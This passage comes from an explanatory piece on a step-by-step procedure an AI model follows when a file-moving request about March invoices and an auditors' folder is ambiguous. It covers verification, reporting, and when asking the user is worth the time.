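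6. It moves the files and compares the result with the plan. The output is 39 files in the auditors' folder, three still in the shared folder and 39 corrected entries in the index. If there are two auditors' folders and the assistant has used the wrong one, every number still matches.
7. It reports what it moved, where the files are now and how to move them back. The user may not read the report in time. Moving a file back is easy, but nobody can undo the auditors' having read it.

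Answering the questions in steps 4 and 5 might take the user three minutes, while a wrong deletion in the earlier example would waste 60. The assistant could skip both steps and go straight to step 6 if the request is routine, has no unexplained detail, and calls for an action that is easy to undo.

The procedure is weakest when nothing in the request hints at another meaning. If the user had written only "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder", the assistant would find no unexplained detail in step 2 and might not think of moving the files in step 3. It would then ask only because deletion is irreversible. If the drive kept deleted files for a month, the assistant would have no reason to ask, and the user would have to notice the mistake in the report.
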